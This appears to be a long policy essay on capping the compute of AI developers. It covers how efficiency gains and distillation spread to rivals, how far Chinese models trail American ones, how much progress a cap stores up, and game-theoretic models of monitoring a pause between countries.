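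Whether outsiders could still see the competition depends on the registry and the audits, and a cap doesn't automatically bring either. If a law only capped training runs and, like the EU's AI Act, relied on companies' own figures, outsiders would know about as little as they do now. They could end up knowing less, because a company that had moved compute into experiments might stop voluntarily publishing figures that showed how much it had moved.

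The timing of disclosure could matter too. If companies began disclosing their chip use a year before a cap, auditors would have a record of each company's normal use and could ask why a supposed customer's use, or a category of safety work, had suddenly grown when the cap took effect. If disclosure and the cap began on the same day, each company's first report would already reflect any changes it had made to prepare for the cap.

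## Whether efficiency gains spread to rivals

Critics of caps expect companies to hide their research and expect rivals to benefit from it. Both can happen only if the secrecy is temporary. A company conceals a method while developing it, and rivals gain some of the benefit once the company releases a model that uses it. How much they gain, and how soon, depends on how the benefit reaches them.

### Routes and delays

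Publication used to be the fastest way for efficiency gains to reach rivals. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, conclude that unpublished improvements now spread mainly when employees change companies.

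Rivals can also work out a method from very little information, because knowing that something is possible makes it worth trying. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team knew only its broad design, yet within seven months the team used about half the compute to build a system that scored 80 percent on a standard accuracy measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90 percent. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies followed within months, some using several times less compute. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after the announcement.

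A company that understands a method still has to train a model that uses it. That might take three months, during which the leaders move further ahead. The company also has to find out which details matter, since a demonstration seldom reveals them.

Finished models spread faster than training methods. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it, and the developer can't take it back. A thief who copies the weights gains the same capability without waiting for a release. Distillation is slower and gives only part of the capability, but it requires no theft. Customers who buy access to a model can train their own model on its answers, even if the company keeps its training method secret.

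A new method could stay hidden from inspectors for months and still help competitors within a year. Methods that a company uses only internally may stay hidden longer, and would reach rivals mainly through theft, departing staff or independent discovery. Barnett's catalogue of innovations suggests that independent discovery will often take little compute.

### Why the leaders can stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues define compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets for a given amount of money:

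performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h converts money into operations and improves as chips get cheaper, while f_a converts operations into performance and improves with better algorithms. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Greater efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that the same investment buys better performance, so developers with the most compute can reach capabilities that nobody had before. Because both can happen at once, leading companies can stay ahead while their older capabilities spread.

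Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's training compute, uses equally good methods, and increases its compute just as fast. The follower then reaches any given capability after a delay of:

lag = ln(compute gap) / ln(yearly growth factor of effective compute)

If compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve tenfold, which is Ho's best guess, effective compute grows 40-fold and the lag is 7.5 months. If methods improve only threefold, the lag is 11 months.

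A cap on training runs would weaken the performance effect and leave the access effect alone. If the cap stopped the leader's runs from growing while the follower's grew fourfold a year, the follower would reach the cap in 20 months. After that, the leader could stay ahead only through methods it had kept to itself, a larger experiment budget, or more post-training and inference that the cap didn't count. The critics are therefore right that a training cap could bring more companies to the frontier. But the frontier would be lower than without the cap, and if the cap applied to everyone, the follower's runs would have to stop growing too.

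The performance effect can also weaken without a cap. After handwriting recognisers passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, for example, further investment hardly improved them, so smaller developers caught up. MIT IDE (2026), a research brief from the Initiative on the Digital Economy, argues more generally that returns to training compute diminish, so models trained with modest resources ("meek" models) will approach the performance of the best.

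As an illustration, suppose a model's error, above some unavoidable minimum, is proportional to compute^(−0.1). A company with ten times its rival's compute would have an error of 0.79 when the rival's was 1. If effective compute then grew a thousandfold for both, the leader's error would be 0.40 and the rival's 0.50. The gap would have halved, even though the leader still had ten times the compute.

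A small lead can still be valuable where developers compete directly, such as in financial trading, and it can also matter for safety. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the largest developers' models, which gives governments time to prepare before others can reproduce them. In the example above, that time is 7 to 11 months. A training cap would postpone the danger but could shorten this warning period, because more companies would be close behind the leader.

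### Chip export controls as a test

The closest real test of a compute limit is the American controls on selling advanced chips to China. They limit only some developers, so companies outside China kept training and releasing larger models and publishing some of their ideas, and Chinese companies could learn from all of it. Followers would have less to copy if a cap held back every leading company, so in this respect the controls probably make adaptation look easier than it would be under a universal cap.

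In another respect, the export controls on chips make progress under a training-compute cap look harder than it would be. A shortage of chips restricts experiments and inference as well as training. Under a cap, an American company would keep all its chips and could search for better methods with far more compute than any Chinese company has had. The controls also leaked. Epoch AI lists smuggling and renting chips through cloud companies among the ways Chinese developers may add to their compute.

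The best-known example is DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, about an eleventh as many as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips so that it would comply with the first American export rules.

The comparison overstates DeepSeek's advantage. Llama 3.1 405B is a poor baseline because it used an unusually large amount of compute for what it could do. It is also a dense model, which uses all of its parameters for every word, while V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion. Closed American models of the time may have been as efficient as V3, but their developers didn't publish the figures. If DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of stronger models, V3's total also excludes the compute used for those models.

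Both totals cover only the final training run and leave out experiments. This affects DeepSeek's total more than its ratio to Meta's, since Meta ran experiments too. In Denain and Wu's estimates for three other companies, final runs made up 10 to 23 percent of spending on research compute. If DeepSeek was similar and chip-hours tracked spending, its research used roughly 12 to 29 million chip-hours in total. The published total would then greatly understate the compute another company would need to repeat the work from scratch.

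Other differences make DeepSeek's gain look smaller than it was. An H800 does less work per hour than an H100 in large training runs, because the chips spend more time waiting for data from each other. V3 also outscored Llama 3.1 405B on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek published, so matching Llama's scores would have taken even less compute.

A company short of chips seems to have made training much cheaper than at least one richer competitor had, without showing that it had overtaken the most efficient American companies. In a guest essay for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson concludes that hardware controls slow progress by making it harder to find and test the methods that work best at scale, but probably won't stop it.

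### Companies with a tenth of the compute

Epoch AI considers how much a company with a tenth of a rival's compute can make up the difference through better efficiency. A gap that large is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. Efficiency gains help a smaller company catch up only if they help it more than they help the leader.

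A shortage of compute may push smaller companies to invent better methods and to take risks that would be expensive in a larger run. But many of the most notable innovations, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which had the most compute. These companies can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 for junior researchers at DeepSeek.

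Copying doesn't clearly favour the smaller companies either. The leaders can read their followers' papers and inspect their open models, and they also hire staff from them. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if copying could replace most of the research.

Distillation is the most promising option. DeepSeek trained several smaller Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. The table gives their scores on AIME, a competition for strong high school math students; MATH, a broader set of math problems; and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

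| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smaller models kept most of R1's score on MATH but lost much more on the harder tests, so results on MATH alone would make distillation look far more powerful than it is. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad set of skills several-fold, but not tenfold. It concludes that companies with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete fully at the frontier, though it calls the evidence patchy and doesn't rule out a breakthrough that would change this conclusion.

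### How far behind Chinese models are

Two years after the controls tightened, Chinese models were close behind American ones, though the size of the gap depends on the measure. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its capability index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months (range 4 to 14). In the earlier example, a tenfold compute gap with shared methods would produce a lag of about that size, but so would other combinations of compute and secrecy.

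The most recent measurement is from December 2026. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached the level of a proprietary American model within 93 days. But that American model was not the best available, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was still 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

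Some of the disagreement arises because evaluators choose different tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model looked comparable to American models only two months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and two of them used questions that developers could not have trained on.

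DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on a 2024 university mathematics contest, but on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Scores near the maximum can hide differences between models, so figures like the 3 percent gap in the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) warrant caution.

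Assessments of Kimi K3, launched in July 2026, also differed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that it cost 40 percent less than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and ranked above it on Arena, where people vote on which of two answers they prefer. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the leading American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. In 41 attempts to exploit browser flaws, it never took full control of a target, while the strongest models did so 20 times on average.

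Estimates also disagree because they turn scores into months of lag in different ways, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose a Chinese model released in December scores between American models from March and July. The lag is nine months if it is compared with the March model and five if it is compared with the July model. Fitting a smooth line through each country's results avoids that choice but can hide a sudden change in the trend.

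Most of the estimates still fall between four and nine months. Hacking ability seems to have become easier to copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag of open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. The gap could widen again. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind amid export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

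None of these figures shows how large the gap would be without export controls. Despite the controls, Chinese companies have stayed close behind the leaders, but they have not overtaken them. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap may be widening.

### How much distillation explains

Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on the output of American models. Reuters adds that this practice, known as distillation, could undercut the chip controls by letting Chinese developers draw on the abilities of their American rivals' models. Distillation is common elsewhere and isn't illegal in itself.

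The most specific public figures come from Anthropic. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in the newsletter Interconnects, points out that the use was very uneven. DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000 exchanges, too few to make much difference to a new model, while Moonshot AI had 3.4 million and MiniMax 13 million.

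Lambert estimates that the exchanges by Moonshot AI and MiniMax could have produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve post-training substantially. The comparable training set for Olmo 3, an open American model, had 20 billion tokens. Lambert also describes distillation as a way for a company to use more compute than it owns, because another company's chips generate the data. Accessing a banned AI service is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

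The benefit of distillation may be shrinking as reinforcement learning becomes more important, because a company has to generate most of its model's attempts with its own chips. Lambert says in *How distillation is used today* that outputs from a stronger model are most useful for starting work in a new field. After that, a developer still has to filter data, generate more of it and run extensive reinforcement learning. The best teacher is often a smaller model rather than the strongest one. Kimi K3 came out too soon after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for that model to have been much use as a teacher.

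Other observers agree that ending distillation would not stop Chinese progress. The blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) describes synthetic data from frontier models as a good start for training a reasoning model, but far from the main source of progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent companies more than large ones such as ByteDance, which have plenty of their own data.

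A rough calculation shows that these views aren't very far apart. Suppose distillation lets a follower train a given model with a third of the compute, which is within the several-fold range of savings that Epoch AI considers plausible. If effective compute grows 40-fold a year, ending distillation would add a little under four months to the follower's lag. At 12-fold growth, it would add about five. Either delay is large relative to a seven-month gap, so distillation could undercut the controls, but even without it Chinese companies would be less than a year or so behind.

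### Whether an American cap would hand China the lead

A common objection to an American cap is that China would use the time to get ahead. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. The strength of this reply depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American work.

Suppose Chinese companies are seven months behind and a cap halves the speed of American progress. If the Chinese companies don't depend on American work, they catch up in 14 months. If half of their progress comes from copying, they slow down too, but only after they have used up what American companies had already achieved, and they catch up in about 21 months in total. If all of it comes from copying, they never catch up. If the cap instead made American progress three times slower, as the AI Futures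 Project's simulation implies for a large cut in research compute, the 14 and 21 months would fall to 10.5 and 14.

A one-year cap that halved American progress would therefore leave the United States narrowly ahead even if China didn't depend on American progress at all, but a threefold slowdown would not. If Chinese progress comes mostly from distilling American models, there is less reason to fear an American slowdown, because distillation can't take a model far beyond the one it learns from. There is more reason to fear it if Chinese companies are strong researchers in their own right, as Lambert and others believe.

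In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the American advantage is mainly in compute. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because research speed rises less than proportionally with compute, Parrack estimates that the American company does research about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable models. An American company could therefore slow its research a good deal and still match its rival's pace.

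If both companies would normally spend 64 percent of their compute on capabilities research, the share in Larsen and Dean's example, cutting the American company's share to about 18 percent would erase its advantage in research compute. At Larsen and Dean's proposed 15 percent, it would have about 18 percent less research compute than its rival, and by Parrack's estimate its research would be about 10 percent slower. It would lose any initial lead only gradually.

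The compute that companies stopped using for research would still be valuable. Parrack argues that if Chinese and American models were about equally capable, the United States could run nine times as many AI workers as China, in the economy or in the military. If China put half its compute into research and American companies together used the same amount for theirs, they would have 17 times as much left for other uses as China. If four American companies each used as much for research as all of China, the ratio would be 14.

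Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its compute when American companies can't. If the ratio of nine to one held at the end of 2025, China had at most about 1.7 million of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counted worldwide, roughly as much as OpenAI alone. A pooled Chinese programme would then have been much larger than a version of OpenAI that could use only 15 percent of its chips for research. An American cap would be safer if it came with a Chinese cap, or with a way for American companies to combine their work on a national project.

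Parrack's other argument is that a lead in methods is worth little if rivals can steal it. Leading American companies aren't on course to protect their models against a capable state, according to a 2024 report from the research institute RAND that Parrack cites, and a slowdown would give them time to improve their security. Racing also causes setbacks that a comparison of speeds leaves out. In 2026, OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

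Nobody can copy a data centre, but an advantage in chips lasts only if China's supply of chips stays limited. Epoch AI thinks the gap in capabilities is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because export controls and slow domestic chip production will hold Chinese companies back. It is less certain about later years, when China may make more advanced chips of its own. It adds that American companies could widen the gap by running more of the best AI models on their own research, which adds to the uncertainty. An American cap on research compute, or a rule that kept the newest models out of research, would remove part of that advantage while leaving Chinese companies free to build the same one.

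## How much progress a cap stores up, and what happens when it ends

A company that obeys a cap for years could still end up close to where it would have been without one, if it can quickly use what it saved up in the meantime. Researchers call this stored progress an overhang. In an AI Impacts article on the subject, Stein-Perlman points out that an overhang does harm only if someone evades the limit or ends it suddenly, and companies then make up most of the lost ground.

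Limits sometimes end suddenly. A law may expire, a court may strike it down, or a government may repeal it after a rival's unexpected success. The American reporting rule for large training runs lasted only fifteen months.

A limit may also fail gradually as better methods bring the forbidden capability within reach of people who ignore it. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, estimates that if the compute needed for a given capability halved every eight months, a rogue developer with a hundredth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in about four and a half years. If methods improved tenfold a year, that would take two years. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause.

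### What piles up under each limit

A limit can leave companies with unused chips, methods or models. A compute overhang consists of existing chips that companies are not allowed to use for the limited kind of work. An algorithmic overhang, which Lifland calls a "software overhang", consists of methods that researchers know but have not yet used in a large training run. Larsen and colleagues use the term "AI capability" overhang for strong models that a company has but is not allowed to use for research. They compared proposals in December 2026 and found that almost every way of slowing AI creates some kind of overhang. The table extends their comparison to limits they did not discuss.

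| Limit | What builds up |
|---|---|
| Ceiling on the compute of one training run | Chips for larger runs, and methods that help only in larger runs |
| Cap on a company's chips | Methods that need more chips than the company may use |
| Cap on compute for research | Chips that serve customers but could go back to research |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Methods and data good enough to break the limit |
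| Limit on measured capability | Chips and methods together |
| Minimum age for models used in research | Strong models that may not yet do research |

Companies could use some of these faster than others. They could put a finished model to work on research the day a restriction ended. They could use a known method only after a training run, which might take three months. Spare chips would let them start a larger run immediately, but if the cap had also held back research, they would still have to do the experiments they had missed.

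Some progress would build up even during a complete halt to training. Lifland and colleagues expect that companies forced to spend all their compute on customers might generate training data for later use, and that their engineers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

Suppose a regulator caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP for two years while chip stocks grow fourfold a year. When the cap ends, companies have 16 times as much compute as when it began. If their methods improved threefold a year, the models they trained under the cap already use that ninefold gain, so only the 16-fold gain in compute is left to use. On a logarithmic scale, that is 56 percent of the 144-fold growth they would have had without the cap. A freeze on measured capability would have stored up all of that growth.

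A shortage of chips would not hold the companies back. With 16 times the chips that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, a company that used a tenth of a year's capacity on one training run could reach about 320 times the old ceiling.

A cap on the share of compute that goes to research stores up much less progress than a cap on the amount. Under Larsen and Dean's 15 percent cap, research compute could jump 4.3-fold when the cap ended, whether it had lasted one year or five. Under Westover's cap on the amount, research compute after two years of fourfold growth would be about a hundredth of what it could be. This stricter cap slows research more, but it also allows a far larger jump when it ends.

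The 16-fold figure may be too high. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds a year to the time needed to build it. On that assumption, the number of chips would grow about 5.6-fold in two years instead of 16-fold. Epoch AI adds that companies could still enlarge their training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips.

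### Catching up or starting again from behind

Stein-Perlman describes two simple models of what happens next. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and a company that pauses returns to the curve when it is free to. In the other, progress resumes at its old speed from where the company stopped, so a complete two-year pause delays all later progress by two years. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere between them but doesn't know where.

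If compute normally grows fourfold while methods improve threefold, companies make about 10.6 months' worth of normal progress during a two-year freeze and fall 13.4 months behind. If progress only returns to its normal pace afterward, they stay 13.4 months behind. To close the whole gap in three months, they would have to advance about 5.5 times as fast as usual. To close it in a year, they would have to advance about twice as fast.

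To choose between the models, Stein-Perlman asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained in 2018 with as much compute would have been. If it would have been much weaker, then compute alone doesn't put a company back on the curve. A run far larger than any before it may also fail in ways that intermediate runs would have revealed, and the company would lack the experience, revenue and staff that those runs would have brought.

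*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a forum post drafted in August 2023, adds that a pause would reduce nearly every input to AI progress at once. Companies would buy fewer chips, chipmakers would invest less in new ones, and fewer people would enter the field. Some of this work has to happen in order, so it might take nearly as long after a pause as it would have taken without one. The argument is strong for a complete halt but much weaker for a cap on single training runs, because companies could still sell their existing models, buy chips to serve customers, and run experiments.

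A reader of the AI Impacts article suggested that models trained after a cap might even be better than if there had been no cap. Frontier developers focus on getting any benefit from the largest amount of compute available, so their models may be inefficient. A cap would make them look for efficient methods, and some of those methods might also work in larger runs after the cap ended. Stein-Perlman doubted this, because companies already want better methods, and even DeepSeek, which was short of chips, didn't clearly overtake the most efficient American companies.

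The choice of model also affects the objection that a country loses its lead for good by pausing alone. If a company that pauses returns quickly to its old curve, it also regains its old lead. Critics who warn of a large burst after a cap therefore can't raise this objection with equal confidence, though they can still argue that a rival might do something irreversible in the meantime.

### Removing a ceiling in steps

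A government can prevent a sudden burst by raising the ceiling gradually. Stein-Perlman advises designers of a ceiling to decide at the start what will replace it. After the two-year freeze, the ceiling is one-sixteenth of the size that runs would have reached. If it then rises 16-fold a year, runs return to their old path in two years, and effective compute grows about 1.6 times as fast as normal on a logarithmic scale. Raising it eightfold a year takes four years, at about 1.3 times the normal speed. If it rises only fourfold a year, companies never catch up.

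These gentler endings work only if the government can still enforce the ceiling, and the stored compute remains in the meantime. At the 8-fold rate, companies would have a reason to lobby against the rule, or to break it, for four more years.

Steps can also depend on safety results. Pachocki's proposal, which Davidmanheim quotes, is for "successive limits" on pretraining loss. Companies that had saved up better methods might jump to each new limit as soon as it took effect, so the size of each step would determine the size of each burst of progress. Carlsmith favours something similar for restraint in general. He would prefer a standard that applies at every stage of development, and is relaxed if unapproved projects are catching up, to a single pause followed by an unrestricted race.

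A limit on pretraining loss would store less progress if post-training can keep improving models without better base models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared openly available reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open models (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75). If that held for the leading companies, two years under such a limit would bring about 12.5 months of progress and store about 11.5. Across the confidence interval, stored progress ranges from 6 to nearly 16 months. Ivanov doubts that the result would hold if post-training and inference were the only ways left to improve a model, since companies would then put far more effort into them.

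Larsen and colleagues expect that a company freed from such a limit, or one that broke it, could return to roughly the original trend. They add that there might never be a burst of progress if the limit lasts or governments lift it gradually.

### Overhangs in other technologies

If a pause usually led to a burst of progress, there should be examples in other technologies. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs for them and published the results as *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*. Most of the graphs came from a database of 135 technologies' costs and output and from 21 case studies by AI Impacts. Heninger looked for a clear trend that an outside cause interrupted, followed by fast growth back to the trend because the technology's inputs had improved in the meantime.

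In one case, the land speed record, progress nearly returned to its old trend after a long delay. Nobody broke the record between 1939 and 1947, and large gains began only in 1963, when a car with a jet engine first set it. The Second World War had interrupted car racing while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, and private buyers could not get those engines until after 1958. Speeds then rose very fast for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend, and another pause followed. Little money or prestige depended on the record, so a lack of interest may explain part of the delay.

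The graph for optical cables shows a pause followed by faster growth, but the pause had a technical cause, because engineers had to make three changes at once to reach the next generation. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Heninger found no figures for production costs, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. In most of the other graphs with a pause, growth afterwards was no faster than before.

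Heninger suggests several reasons. Temporary rules tend to become permanent, or to give way to other rules. Biologists stopped all recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and later resumed them under strict guidelines. Investors and students leave a field that governments have restricted. A pause in AI would also reduce demand for the chips that AI depends on.

A commenter on the forum post cites the Washington Naval Treaty as an objection. By the commenter's count, the United States built only ten new battleships after the limits lapsed in 1936, but 141 aircraft carriers. Those numbers fit the idea of a burst after a cap ends, including the shift to a different kind of ship, but the United States built most of the carriers for World War II.

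A more serious weakness is that Heninger's cases differ from AI in the step that matters most, which is putting the improved input to use. A jet engine helped a racing driver only after someone had designed a new car around it. AI companies already know that more compute makes models better, and a company that bought chips during the cap to serve customers could move them to training within days. Few technologies have been frozen while their main input kept improving, so the search also had few chances to find a burst of progress after a freeze. The search gives a reason not to assume a complete catch-up, but little guidance on how large a partial one would be.

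OpenAI's pretraining record is more recent evidence for a burst, if gw is right that the company applied two years of stored research and its spare compute at about the same time. Cotra and Denain date the change to February 2026. At the rates they calculate, log-perplexity fell by about 0.07 in the roughly three years before that month and by about 0.12 in the nine months after it. If so, a leading company can turn two years of stored progress into better models in under a year. But nobody knows how low OpenAI's loss would have been if the scaling had worked, and AI was speeding up the company's research at the same time. The pause also came from inside the company, as it did with optical cables.

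### Why a pause between rivals gets harder to keep

Stored compute can cause trouble before anyone uses it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies two countries that agree to stop improving their AI but keep buying chips. One is six months ahead. If the follower cheats, the leader has to notice and restart before the follower overtakes it, and the leader has less time to do so as the chips accumulate.

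In Gan's model, the follower makes progress through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows down as the gap shrinks. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed and the leader stops completely, the follower catches up after:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If u is about 3.9, the follower takes twice its original lag to catch up, because the last part of the gap is the slowest to close. A six-month lag then takes 12 months to close. In the full model, copying supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

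During an agreed pause, the gap between leader and follower stays the same, but compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the follower's own research would go twice as fast after a year. A secret programme started at the beginning of the pause would take 12 months to catch up. One started a year into the pause would take 8.6 months, and one started after two years would take 5.7 months.

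Gan then asks how much monitoring would stop a country from cheating. In the example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race, and a country that cheats without a response from the other gets 3.2. Monitoring detects cheating at an average rate of m times a month, so the chance of detecting it within w months is 1 − e^(−m × w). After a detection the other country restarts, and both race. Cheating doesn't pay if:

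2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−m × w) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−m × w))

Monitoring deters cheating when m × w is at least 0.383, a 32 percent chance of detection, where m is the level of monitoring and w is the response time in months. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing, so m can be at most about 0.056 and w must be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months after 18.9 months. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs each country more than it gains from the pause.

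The date moves a great deal when the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
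| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It can't start |

Shared safety research makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both sides. In the 36-month pause in the third row, a follower that started cheating after month 31.8 would not catch up before the scheduled restart.

All of these dates depend on assumed inputs. Gan took the six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and the level of risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and chose the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrations. The payoffs also assume milder risks than the development scenario behind them. When Gan uses the scenario's 75 percent risk of catastrophe in the game, a race becomes so dangerous that the leader would at first rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, and the pause can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. At a 25 percent risk, the countries gain too little from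 pausing to cover the cost of monitoring, and the pause fails almost immediately.

Gan also counts it as a loss if the follower merely passes the frozen frontier. A follower that cheated from the first day of a 36-month pause would pass it, but the leader would still be first to reach AI that outperforms top human experts, at month 39.6. Countries that care only about reaching that level first would have less reason to cheat than the example suggests.

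As long as chips keep accumulating, a country that decides to break the agreement can do it faster each year. This trend is much better founded than the dates. An agreement that also limited new chips would stop it, and in Gan's tests the growth rate of compute was one of the two inputs that changed the date most. Without that limit, monitoring would have to become quicker every year, and inspectors would have to plan for this from the start.

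Lifland and colleagues describe unused compute as "dry tinder" that could make AI development very fast once an agreement dissolved. The danger grows with the length of the pause, and the pause in the AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2040*, lasts five years. The group therefore included "mutually assured compute destruction" in the scenario, so that both sides would lose their chips if the agreement broke down, instead of being free to use them. They think such a measure matters less for an American cap without an agreement, which they expect to last about a year at most.

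### Time gained against a later burst

The argument against a cap that ends in a burst of progress is that people learn more from a steady rise in capability than from a standstill followed by a jump. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* illustrates this with a scale on which dangerous capabilities appear at 10 points. Steady progress from 0 to 10 gives researchers time with models at every level, while a cap that holds capability at 0 until a final jump to 10 gives them almost none. The paper then questions the argument, which assumes that people know the danger starts at 10 and not at 7 or 2, that the jump covers all ten points, and that some of what researchers learn from a model at 8 points still applies at 10.

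The two-year freeze gives a numerical example of the trade-off. Suppose dangerous capability is two years of normal progress away, and call the second of those years the final stretch. The last column shows how many early months one month in the final stretch must be worth for steady progress to be the better choice.

| What happens | Danger arrives | Time spent in the final stretch | Value of a late month at which steady progress wins |
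|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | Month 24 | 12 months | |
| Freeze, then full catch-up in 3 months | Month 26.5 | 2.2 months | 1.25 early months |
| Freeze, then full catch-up in 12 months | Month 30.3 | 5.7 months | 2 early months |
| Freeze, then normal speed | Month 37.4 | 12 months | Never |

If progress catches up quickly and completely after the freeze, the freeze isn't worthwhile unless early months are worth nearly as much as late ones. If progress resumes without catching up, the freeze is better however the months are weighted, because it adds time early and takes none away late. The forum post argues that researchers would lose much only if the catch-up finished within months, or a year at most, and that companies probably couldn't do it that fast.

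There are good reasons to value late months more than early ones. Stein-Perlman expects that near the end, safety researchers will have stronger models to work with, a clearer idea of what dangerous systems look like, and better opportunities to influence decisions. Governments, auditors and standards bodies would also use the time better if they could see what they were preparing for. Lifland and colleagues agree, and add that capable AI systems could themselves help with safety research. They consider it a weakness of their own compute caps that most of the extra time comes at fairly low levels of capability.

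The starting date therefore matters as much as the ending. If the same two-year freeze began a year later, at the start of the final stretch, companies would spend about 24 months there instead of 12, even if they caught up completely in three months. The catch-up would then carry them quickly through and past the dangerous level, so the government would still need a way to end the freeze in steps. It would also have to recognise when the final stretch began, and if it waited too long, companies might already have finished it.

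Slowing late is dangerous if a rival doesn't slow as well. In a second set of simulations, Gan lets the follower race while the leader obeys domestic rules. Without any rule, the chance of catastrophe somewhere in the world is 80 percent. A ceiling on the leader's monthly risk raises it to 97 percent, and a rule that delays the use of new models in research raises it to 87 percent, although both rules lower the risk from the leader's own AI. They slow the leader mostly at the end, which lets an unrestrained follower catch up when the models are most dangerous. Limiting the leader's research to 5 percent of its compute and giving 25 percent to safety spreads the delay more evenly and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 41 percent. Like the dates for the pause, these figures depend on assumed inputs, but they show that the best time to slow down depends on whether the rival slows too.

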